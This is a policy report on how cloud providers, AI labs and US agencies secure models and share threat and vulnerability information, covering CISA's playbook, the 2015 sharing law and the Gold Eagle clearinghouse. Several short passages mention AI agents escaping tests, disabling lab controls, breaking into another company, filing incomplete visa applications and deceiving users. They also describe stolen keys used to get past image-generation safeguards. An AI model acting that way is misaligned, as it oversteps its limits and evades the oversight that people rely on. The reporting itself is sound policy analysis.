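The sums are large for both cloud providers and AI labs. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon, as index.vn's *OpenAI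 and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports. Microsoft also has a financial interest in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, in which it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, according to Insider.gr's *Η Amazon επενδύει επιπλέον 25 δισ. δολ. στην Anthropic για υποδομές ΑΙ*.

The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic* notes the common criticism that such investments are circular, because the lab spends the provider's money on the provider's own services. The investments also affect security. A provider that discovers a serious lapse at a lab has a financial reason to fix it, since a theft could destroy much of the value of its shares, but also to keep the lapse quiet and avoid suspending the lab.

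### How agencies reach models

Many federal agencies reach a lab's model through a cloud provider that already has FedRAMP authorisation. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's standard security review for the cloud services it uses. An independent assessor usually tests the service against a list of controls, which is longer for services where a breach would do more harm. The version published in 2023 has 156 controls at the Low level, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. Once one agency has accepted the remaining risk, others can reuse the evidence, but each agency must still approve its own use of the service.

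A model inside an authorised cloud benefits from controls the provider has already shown to work, such as those for buildings and hardware. In August 2024 Microsoft received FedRAMP approval at the High level for its Azure OpenAI service in Azure Government, a separate cloud for public bodies. Agencies could then use OpenAI's models there without waiting for OpenAI's own service to go through the full review. FedRAMP assessors examine the service around a model, while Microsoft's and Google's testing agreements with the government cover what the models can do.

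FedRAMP covers only unclassified information. For classified information, providers run classified regions, which are data centres that have no connection to the public internet and are staffed by people with security clearances. In May 2024 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into a cloud of this kind for US intelligence agencies. The model could read their files but did not learn from them. Isolation hides an agency's questions from outsiders, including most of the lab's staff. It also prevents the lab from watching for misuse or quickly replacing a faulty version, so the agency and the provider must do more of this work themselves, within the limits set by the contract.

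Authorisation does not guarantee that the government knows how a provider runs its services. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the commands for them, often without the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for that work within days of the report.

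### What a provider can see and stop

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, where its users connect from, how many chips the customer rents and how much data leaves the account. From the number of chips and the traffic between them, the provider can often guess that a customer is training a large model. It normally promises not to read customers' files, and confidential computing can make that promise harder to break. When the provider itself serves a model, it can also run automatic checks on prompts and answers.

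Cloud providers check new customers' payment details and screen them against sanctions lists, but a criminal can get around these checks with a stolen card, a reseller or a front company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule.

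Even a perfect identity check would not catch someone who takes over an honest customer's account. In 2024 Microsoft found a group using stolen login keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service. The group got around the safeguards on image generation and sold access to others. Microsoft revoked the group's access, sued in December and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the scheme.

A cloud provider can suspend an account much faster than a court can act, but only if it knows of a reason to do so. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and not read the customer's content. It took journalists to alert Microsoft to what a large customer was doing on its machines, which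 shows that a provider's view of its customers' activity is limited.

Suspending a whole lab would cut off every customer who used its models on that cloud, so a provider would probably do it only in an emergency. If an agent escapes a test, the provider can instead shut down just one machine or block its internet connection. This could work even if the agent had disabled the lab's own controls. But the agent's traffic may look like ordinary software traffic, and the provider may not act until the lab calls.

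### The Exchange Online breach

The US government has publicly judged a cloud provider's security at least once, after hackers linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, in the summer of 2023. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

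When someone signs in to such a service, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The mail server lets in anyone whose pass has a valid signature. The hackers had a signing key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made the server also accept it for organisations' accounts, so the hackers could forge passes without knowing anyone's password. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after an attempt to replace them by hand contributed to a major outage.

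The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a licence that included detailed logs of who opened which messages, and its staff had written an alert for unusual access. Customers on cheaper licences did not have those logs. After the breach, Microsoft agreed to give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that President Joe Biden set up by executive order in 2021, published its findings in April 2024. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the key's theft uncorrected for months. When the report came out, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

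The board could not fine companies or force them to give evidence, but its report had some effect. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a House committee that June, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Agencies kept buying Microsoft's services, partly because they had few practical alternatives. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a new board that could take up similar cases and would have the basis in law that the old one lacked.

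### A few strong hosts

Large providers can spend more on security than almost any of their customers. They can design their own chips, employ specialists around the clock and fix a flaw once for everyone. They also see attacks on many customers and can use what they learn from one attack to protect other customers. Few organisations could afford to build an SL5 data centre, so higher standards would probably leave labs with even fewer providers to choose from.

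But when many organisations use the same host, one fault or attack can affect them all. In the Exchange case, one stolen key exposed 22 organisations. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's automated system for managing internet addresses disrupted services in its northern Virginia region, and many unrelated websites and apps stopped working for hours. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres showed that the buildings can be targets too.

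Using several hosts helps with outages but can make theft more likely, because a thief needs only one copy of a lab's weights. If each host has an independent 2 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, keeping copies at three hosts raises the lab's risk from 2 percent to about 5.9 percent. A complete outage becomes less likely, because all three hosts would have to fail at once. Real hosts are not fully independent, since they buy some of the same chips and run some of the same software, so using several protects less against outages than it would if they were.

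A lab could reduce the conflict by keeping its unreleased models with one well-protected host and selling older ones through several. It would then depend heavily on choosing the right host for its most valuable models. If that host's security proved poor, the lab could move the weights but might still have to pay for years of computing it no longer wanted.

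## How do companies and agencies share threat information?

A cloud provider that sees an attack on one lab can warn its other customers, but it usually has no duty to warn a rival provider or the government. Most sharing in the United States is voluntary. CISA has published instructions for sharing threat information, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of the legal consequences of doing so. That law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

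### The 2025 playbook

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in 2021 so that its staff and companies' security teams could plan for attacks and respond to them together. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how JCDC members should share information about attacks on AI systems. It is voluntary and applies to companies that develop, supply or use AI. It covers only security. CISA told companies to use their own procedures for AI safety risks, by which it means risks to life, health, property or the environment.

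Members can send CISA routine information at any time, such as trends they have noticed or reports they are about to publish. When something specific happens, a member emails the JCDC or fills in an encrypted form on CISA's website. A member that uses the form should also email its JCDC representative.

CISA provides a checklist for these reports. The company first describes what happened, how sure it is, and whether it saw the event itself or heard about it from someone else. It adds any threat indicators and the times of suspicious activity. Other items are specific to AI: the model's name and version, what the company knows about the training data, any agents in use, and the outside systems the model could reach. If someone attacked the model with a prompt, the company should include the prompt and the model's response. It should also estimate how many users the incident affected and describe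 any repairs.

CISA accepts incomplete reports. In the first hours of an incident, a company may know only an address and a time, but another company could use those to search its own records. Unpublished methods of exploiting a flaw go through CISA's separate channel for reporting vulnerabilities, because a leak would help attackers.

The sender labels the information under the *Traffic Light Protocol* to show how far recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

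| Label | Who may receive the information | What a bank's analyst may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people the sender gave it to | Act on it, but not tell colleagues |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Brief the bank's own security team |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Also warn a business customer at risk |
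| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Share it with security teams at other banks |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

Ignoring a label is not in itself illegal, but other members may stop sending information to a recipient that does so. Senders also have to balance secrecy against usefulness, because a report marked TLP:RED is unlikely to leak but cannot help a company whose staff never receive it.

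CISA's staff check each report, combine it with others, remove the sender's identity and add information from other sources. They can then notify victims, publish a warning, share a tool that detects the attack, or work with others against the attacker's servers. They may also pass the information, as far as the report's label allows, to other federal agencies, state and local governments, industry and foreign partners.

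### The compromised PyTorch package

CISA's playbook uses the example of a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a free toolkit that many labs use to build and train models. PyTorch's test version for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public store of Python code. The installer gave PyPI priority, so people who installed the test version between 25 and 30 December could receive the attacker's package instead. Security specialists call this *dependency confusion*.

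The malicious package collected details of the machine and some of its files, including the keys that people use to log in to other machines. It disguised this data as ordinary requests to look up internet addresses and sent it to the attacker. If the machine belonged to a researcher at an AI lab, one of those keys might have given the attacker access to a server that held model weights.

Suppose a lab had found the package on one of its machines and the playbook had already existed. The lab would report a confirmed incident and give the package's name and fingerprint, the address it contacted and the dates. Under affected systems, it would list the test version of PyTorch on Linux and note that the stable version was safe. Under mitigation, it would advise others to remove the package and replace any exposed keys. A notice attributed to the attacker claimed that the package was security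 research, so a careful lab would describe the motive as unconfirmed.

The lab would probably want two labels. It could mark the package's name and the attacker's address TLP:CLEAR, because other companies would need them to search their own machines. A list of the lab's stolen keys would be useful to another attacker, so the lab could mark it TLP:RED or leave it out. CISA could compare the report with others, look for further victims and publish a warning without naming the lab.

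In the real case, PyTorch's developers learned of the attack on 30 December and warned users themselves. They renamed the package they depended on and reserved the old name on PyPI with a harmless placeholder. CISA could not have fixed the problem faster, since the developers controlled the code, but it might have reached users who never read PyTorch's announcements.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

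The playbook depends on the 2015 sharing law for its legal protections. The law lets companies share threat information with the government or each other without being sued for it, and rivals can do so without breaking antitrust law. The information is exempt from federal and state freedom of information requests, and agencies may not use it in regulatory enforcement against the company that shared it. Personal information has to be removed first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The service, which advises Congress, adds that recent inspectors' reviews found no sharing of personal information in violation of the law.

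These protections don't stop customers from suing a lab for leaving a server open and losing their data. When a company shares information with the federal government, the liability protection generally applies only if it uses the process that the Department of Homeland Security runs, so a lab that only telephones a contact at another agency may not be protected.

Most importantly for AI, the law covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", the latter meaning ways of detecting or blocking a threat. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) describes an indicator as information used to describe or identify security vulnerabilities and tools, among other things. CISA says information about AI qualifies if it fits one of the two definitions. Congress wrote the definitions before generative AI existed,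 and they fit some AI incidents much better than others.

| What a lab might share | Is it likely to qualify? |
|---|---|
| The internet address an intruder used | Yes. This is a standard indicator |
| A prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's files | Probably, because it describes a way to defeat a security control |
| Traces that the lab's own agent left when it broke into another company | Probably, because other companies could use them to recognise the same attack |
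| Query patterns that suggest distillation | Uncertain. The law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer agreement, and a distiller may simply be using an account in a forbidden way |
| Test results showing that a model deceives its users | Probably not, if the deception threatens no computer system |

The incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's agents would be hard to classify legally as a cyber threat if the agents used the public form as anyone could. The 2015 law might then not stop regulators from using a lab's voluntary report of such an incident as evidence. The incident might also fall outside the playbook, which CISA wrote for security incidents.

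Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence about attacks. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would still like Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation. New definitions would help labs, because a lawyer deciding whether to approve a report during an incident is likely to prefer relying on a clear definition to arguing that an existing one applies.

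### Two lapses and a dispute in the Senate

Congress set the law to expire after ten years, and it has since lapsed twice. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Companies could still share information during those periods, but the law did not protect new sharing at the time. President Trump signed the second renewal on 3 February. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, that renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. A company that shared information in October 2025 was therefore eventually covered, though its lawyers could not have counted on that when it shared.

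The latest extension came in a bill to keep the government funded. The House wanted the bill to run until 4 December. On 8 August, the Senate voted 90–6 for a version that ran until 11 December (MeriTalk, *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*, 2026), and the House accepted that version in September (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). As of late November, the August vote was the Senate's most recent on an extension. It is weak evidence of support for the sharing law itself, because senators could vote against the extension only by voting against funding the government.

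Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants to add a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and he objects to what he describes as FBI threats against Twitter and Facebook. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the law through September 2035. One makes no other changes to the law, while the other renames it and would have covered the 2025 lapse retroactively. Peters accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, whose work on online misinformation under President Biden angered Paul. The law and the agency have little in common beyond their abbreviation, and Paul's amendment would not change how companies exchange threat data.

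Supporters have tried to bypass the committee by putting the renewal in the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July. Section 1706 would extend the law through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations asked the negotiators on 1 November to keep the section. But on 14 July the Senate had voted 50–46 to begin debating its own defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democrats who opposed the motion were concerned about military action against Iran and the bill's cost, so a dispute unrelated to the sharing law was holding up its renewal. After the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of the defence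 bill uncertain.

A long renewal has a better chance of passing in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Maggie Hassan will chair Paul's committee, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), and she co-sponsored Peters's bill for a simple ten-year extension. Congress would still need another short extension to avoid a third lapse before then.

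### Where companies and officials meet

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. The centre would circulate warnings about AI security across the critical infrastructure sectors, so a bank and a hospital that use the same model would hear about an attack on it from one place. At present, the bank might learn about it from the financial sector's centre while the hospital waits for its sector's centre to find out.

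The plan included no opening date or budget for the AI-ISAC, and there has been little public sign of it operating since. The administration moved faster with Gold Eagle, but a clearinghouse for software flaws is not an obvious place to report distillation or an agent that has escaped from a test. An AI-ISAC could take such reports, though its members would have the same doubts about what the 2015 law protects.

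The government has also changed how it plans with industry. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let officials and companies from each sector discuss weaknesses in private. It was exempt from the rules that normally require federal advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public. The Department of Homeland Security closed CIPAC in March 2025 and has since replaced it with a body called ANCHOR-CI.

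Companies object that ANCHOR-CI has no liability shield. The 2015 law protects the sharing of indicators and defensive measures, but much of what a council discusses is neither. An electricity company might want to explain that it has no spare parts for an old control system and could not run the network without that system. Officials would need to know this to plan for an attack, but a plaintiff could use it against the company after a blackout. But a shield that covered everything said in a meeting could help a company avoid responsibility for a danger it had known about for years. A narrower rule could protect the discussion while leaving the company liable for failing to act.

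### How labs warn each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

Sharing information about model capabilities goes beyond what banks normally tell their competitors. A lab that found its new model unexpectedly good at designing a pathogen could warn other labs to test for the same ability. The warning would not involve an attack on a computer, so it probably would not count as a threat indicator. If so, ordinary antitrust law would apply, which allows some cooperation but gives the labs' lawyers more reason to hesitate.

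Distillation raises the same problem. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models through distillation. Sharing helps because a distiller blocked by one lab can open accounts at another. If the first lab passes on the pattern of queries, the second can recognise the customer sooner. But these labs also compete for customers, and a court might be more likely to object to an agreement about whom to refuse service than to an exchange of malicious internet addresses.

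The Forum cannot get a warning to a water company or a hospital by itself. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified at a House hearing on AI security on 4 June 2026, according to *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, said his subcommittee would watch how CISA turned early access to models into practical guidance for infrastructure operators.

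### Is legal fear the main obstacle?

Industry groups usually blame legal uncertainty for poor sharing. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that uncertainty over liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) lists insufficient data sharing among the main challenges that several of the experts identified. GAO asks policymakers to consider long-term liability protection, among other measures.

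Some evidence suggests that the 2015 law has helped. In July 2025 GAO found that it had improved sharing. Wiley Rein credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, in which cooperation between companies and the FBI led to warnings for 80 other countries. But the firm advises companies that benefit from the law, and some of that cooperation might have happened without it.

Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse in the legal protections appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, and Daniel has not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. This suggests that fear of lawsuits may not be the main obstacle. But the lapses were short, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law. Daniel also thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing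 more. Many AI companies are new to this kind of exchange, so they may behave differently from established security firms.

Another explanation is that companies get too little back from the government. In 2023 GAO described a case in which the FBI briefed an outside partner about a threat about five months after it was identified. By then an attacker could have finished the attack. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system sends indicators directly between computers and should be much faster. Yet the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022. The 2015 law was fully in force in those years, so a lack of legal protection cannot explain the fall.

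The same inspector general later found that CISA had not finalised its plans for automated sharing after the law's expiry, according to HSToday's *OIG*. Daniel says CISA is also sending fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds explanatory detail to only some of the flaws in its public records. He attributes both changes to cuts in staff and funding, which a liability shield would not reverse.

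AI is likely to make slow sharing even less useful. According to GAO, an attacker in June 2026 used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and look for ways past them. An attacker who can revise a program quickly can also change its fingerprint, so a warning that lists only the old fingerprint may be out of date when it arrives. A description of the attacker's method would stay useful longer, but one person usually has to write it and another has to understand it.

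Fear of legal consequences probably deters labs from sharing information more than it deters banks. Banks have shared indicators for years and know which ones the law covers, whereas a lab with a misbehaving model may not know whether the law covers what it would report. A better definition of what is covered could persuade the lab to send its first report, but whether it keeps reporting probably depends more on what CISA does with the reports it receives.

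### The 72-hour rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require some companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. A power company that concluded at noon on Monday that an intruder had entered its control system would have until noon on Thursday to report it.

The duty does not apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed one in April 2024, and companies objected to its scope, its cost and its overlap with other requirements. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent its final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It will not be clear which organisations the rule covers, or whether they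 include any AI labs, until it is published.

| | Sharing under the 2015 law | Reporting under the 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any company that wants to | Covered organisations in critical sectors |
| What they send | Signs of a threat, ideally before it does damage | An account of a serious incident or a ransom payment |
| When | At any time | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom |
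| Who receives it | Other companies, the government or both | CISA |

The Congressional Research Service regards voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting as complementary, and has raised the possibility that Congress could require some of the sharing that is now voluntary, for instance by cloud providers. Mandatory reporting gives CISA a fuller picture because it includes companies that would rather not report, but it does not oblige CISA to send anything useful in return. It also would not cover every incident that worries officials. An AI agent that behaved strangely in a test but harmed no computer system might not count as a cyber incident, and several of the late notifications of 2026 concerned the behaviour of labs' own agents.

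A company may also have to tell several regulators about the same attack. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found in July that multiple sectors face potentially duplicative reporting requirements. Companies can face different forms and deadlines while their security teams are still trying to remove the intruder. On 9 November CISA released a more detailed form for voluntary reports. The form doesn't change who has to report, but it uses standard terms for attackers' techniques so that CISA staff can connect incidents that look unrelated.

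## How are flaws found by AI reported and fixed?

A threat indicator helps a company recognise an attack, but fixing the flaw the attack exploits stops it from working. AI models now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Since April 2026, labs, agencies and software companies have set up several competing schemes to handle reports of these flaws.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to organisations that could use the model for defence. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

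Partners could search their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use of the model, after which they would have to pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code, and the programme put far more money into running the model than into helping them fix flaws.

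Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. But when Anthropic announced the programme, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found.

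Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed flaws much faster than the PHP team did. Its April release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla employs engineers who work on the browser full time, whereas PHP depends on a small, mostly part-time team.

Anthropic could not describe most of its findings without helping attackers. For some of them, it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text of its report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the company wrote the report before publishing the fingerprint.

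### One flaw's route through Gold Eagle

Anthropic chose who could join Glasswing, but anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that opened in July, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Officials have only outlined the process, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in a free library for opening compressed files. Banks and hospitals use the library, and one unpaid programmer maintains it.

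The lab first reports the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* shows what such a report usually contains. The finder names the product and version, describes the flaw, and explains what an attacker would need to exploit it and what they would gain. The finder also says which tools found the flaw, attaches a working demonstration if there is one, and may use a pseudonym.

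Gold Eagle then has to validate the report. An engineer or an AI tool could run the demonstration on the version the lab named and see whether the library fails as described. Experts disagree about how much maintainers need this help. Dan Lorenc, whose firm Chainguard later broke the PHP embargo, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that concern about false AI reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become better at sorting real flaws from AI's mistakes. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), the consultant Cian Heasley says AI is still producing more credible-looking reports that all need checking. Both could be right, since a company that has used Mythos for months probably sends better reports than a stranger with a cheaper model.

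The next step is to remove duplicate reports, which might save maintainers time. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three labs each report 100 flaws. All three found the same 60, and each found 40 that the others missed. The labs have sent 300 reports, but these cover only 60 + (3 × 40) = 180 distinct flaws. If a maintainer needs two hours to understand each report, pooling the reports and removing duplicates cuts the work from 600 hours to 360.

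The pool also shows which 60 flaws all three models found independently, which no lab could learn from its own list. An attacker with a similar model would probably find those flaws too, so maintainers might want to fix them early. The pool removes fewer duplicates if a lab stays out. If only two labs join, their 200 reports become 140, but the third lab sends its 100 straight to the maintainers, who then receive 240 in all.

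CISA and CERT/CC rank the remaining flaws using a shared method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, as K&L Gates notes. It uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. In CISA's version, reviewers ask whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and how badly a failure would affect the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately. The compression fault would rank fairly high even before any attack, because hospitals use the library and an attacker could send malicious files automatically.

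A flaw that needs coordinated disclosure then goes to VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where the finder, the software's makers and the coordinators can discuss it privately. According to CISA's later description, Gold Eagle first screens the reports, and those that qualify open a case in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Some accounts of the launch instead described VINCE as the entrance to Gold Eagle.

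Carnegie Mellon hosted VINCE from 2020, with CISA as sponsor. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and hosts and manages it itself. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, but people can still contact CERT/CC through VINCE.

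A team of industry and government engineers helps triage and repair flaws, a White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In the compression example, the team might write a patch for the maintainer to review. CISA aims to publish at the same time as the software's maker and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, so that users learn of the flaw and the remedy together. If a maker does not respond, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to reach it. The banks and hospitals still have to install the patch, and many may not know that a product they bought contains the library.

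### What the government has made public

When the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, it named the agencies behind it but described the private participants only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Anthropic has said it would take part and is the only lab publicly known to have agreed, but there is no public list of members. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, an official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws.

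Published results are even scarcer. In July the White House said Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Neither statement gives the number of flaws received, the share that were duplicates or the number that makers have fixed.

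Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline might be how long it takes to patch comparable software after a flaw is reported. Even then, a shorter delay could come from better AI coding tools rather than the clearinghouse.

### Can maintainers fix flaws this quickly?

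Software makers and researchers had published more than 67,000 new CVE records in 2026 by 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). The article cites a projection of about 96,000 for the full year. A mid-year forecast by FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, had predicted roughly 66,000. AI is only one cause of the growth, since submissions had already risen by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025.

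Users were slow to install fixes even for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the median time to fully patch such a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43, and that only 26 percent of these flaws had been completely dealt with, according to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). Attackers also often exploit flaws before a patch exists; in March the security firm Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. A clearinghouse that only speeds up reporting would lengthen the queues for writing and installing patches.

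Gazlay says "most vulnerabilities don't need to get patched". He wants proof that someone can exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to act, and he advises agencies to start with internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to use. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

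This advice is sensible for an agency with more patches than its staff can apply. It helps maintainers less, because somebody has to study a flaw before deciding that it is harmless. AI can also make such decisions out of date. Gazlay said his team used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw in common software, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. The PHP memory fault had also seemed impossible to exploit until researchers used AI. Officials may need to retest the flaws they ranked lowest whenever a much stronger model appears.

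### A single store of unfixed flaws

People who find flaws usually report them to the maker of the affected software, so the details of unfixed flaws are scattered among thousands of companies and projects. Gold Eagle and its disclosure platform gather many of these details together. Moussouris compares a successful break-in to hitting "the bug jackpot all in one place". A thief would get descriptions of the flaws, working demonstrations and an official ranking of which flaws matter most.

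At the launch, a White House official said that administrators were creating a system to send flaws to the people who needed them without leaks. Two incidents raise the question of whether the agencies can protect it. Luta Security points out that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts were in a public code repository for six months. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in 'cybersecurity incident'* reports that the unit began investigating unauthorised access to some of its systems in November. Neither incident involved Gold Eagle, but both concerned departments that run it.

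K&L Gates saw Carnegie Mellon's role as a safeguard for companies' secrets. The university's Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre, so it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms. Those rules help only while the institute holds the information. CISA now hosts its own cases, so the government holds more of them directly. That could simplify legal protection for companies, since they no longer have to ask whether sending a report to a university counts as sharing it with the government.

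A store can also leak without a break-in, as happened with the PHP embargo, and every additional recipient adds to the risk. Gold Eagle could limit the damage by deleting a working demonstration once the maintainer has it and by warning most users only when a patch is ready. Power companies and hospitals that cannot patch quickly might object, because they would lose time to prepare other defences.

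### Does the government need its own clearinghouse?

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job. He would rather restore CISA's staff and its relationships with industry, because Congress had given the agency this task. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse when existing channels were short of resources. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size. According to Cybersecurity Dive, reports could wait for weeks or months without more money.

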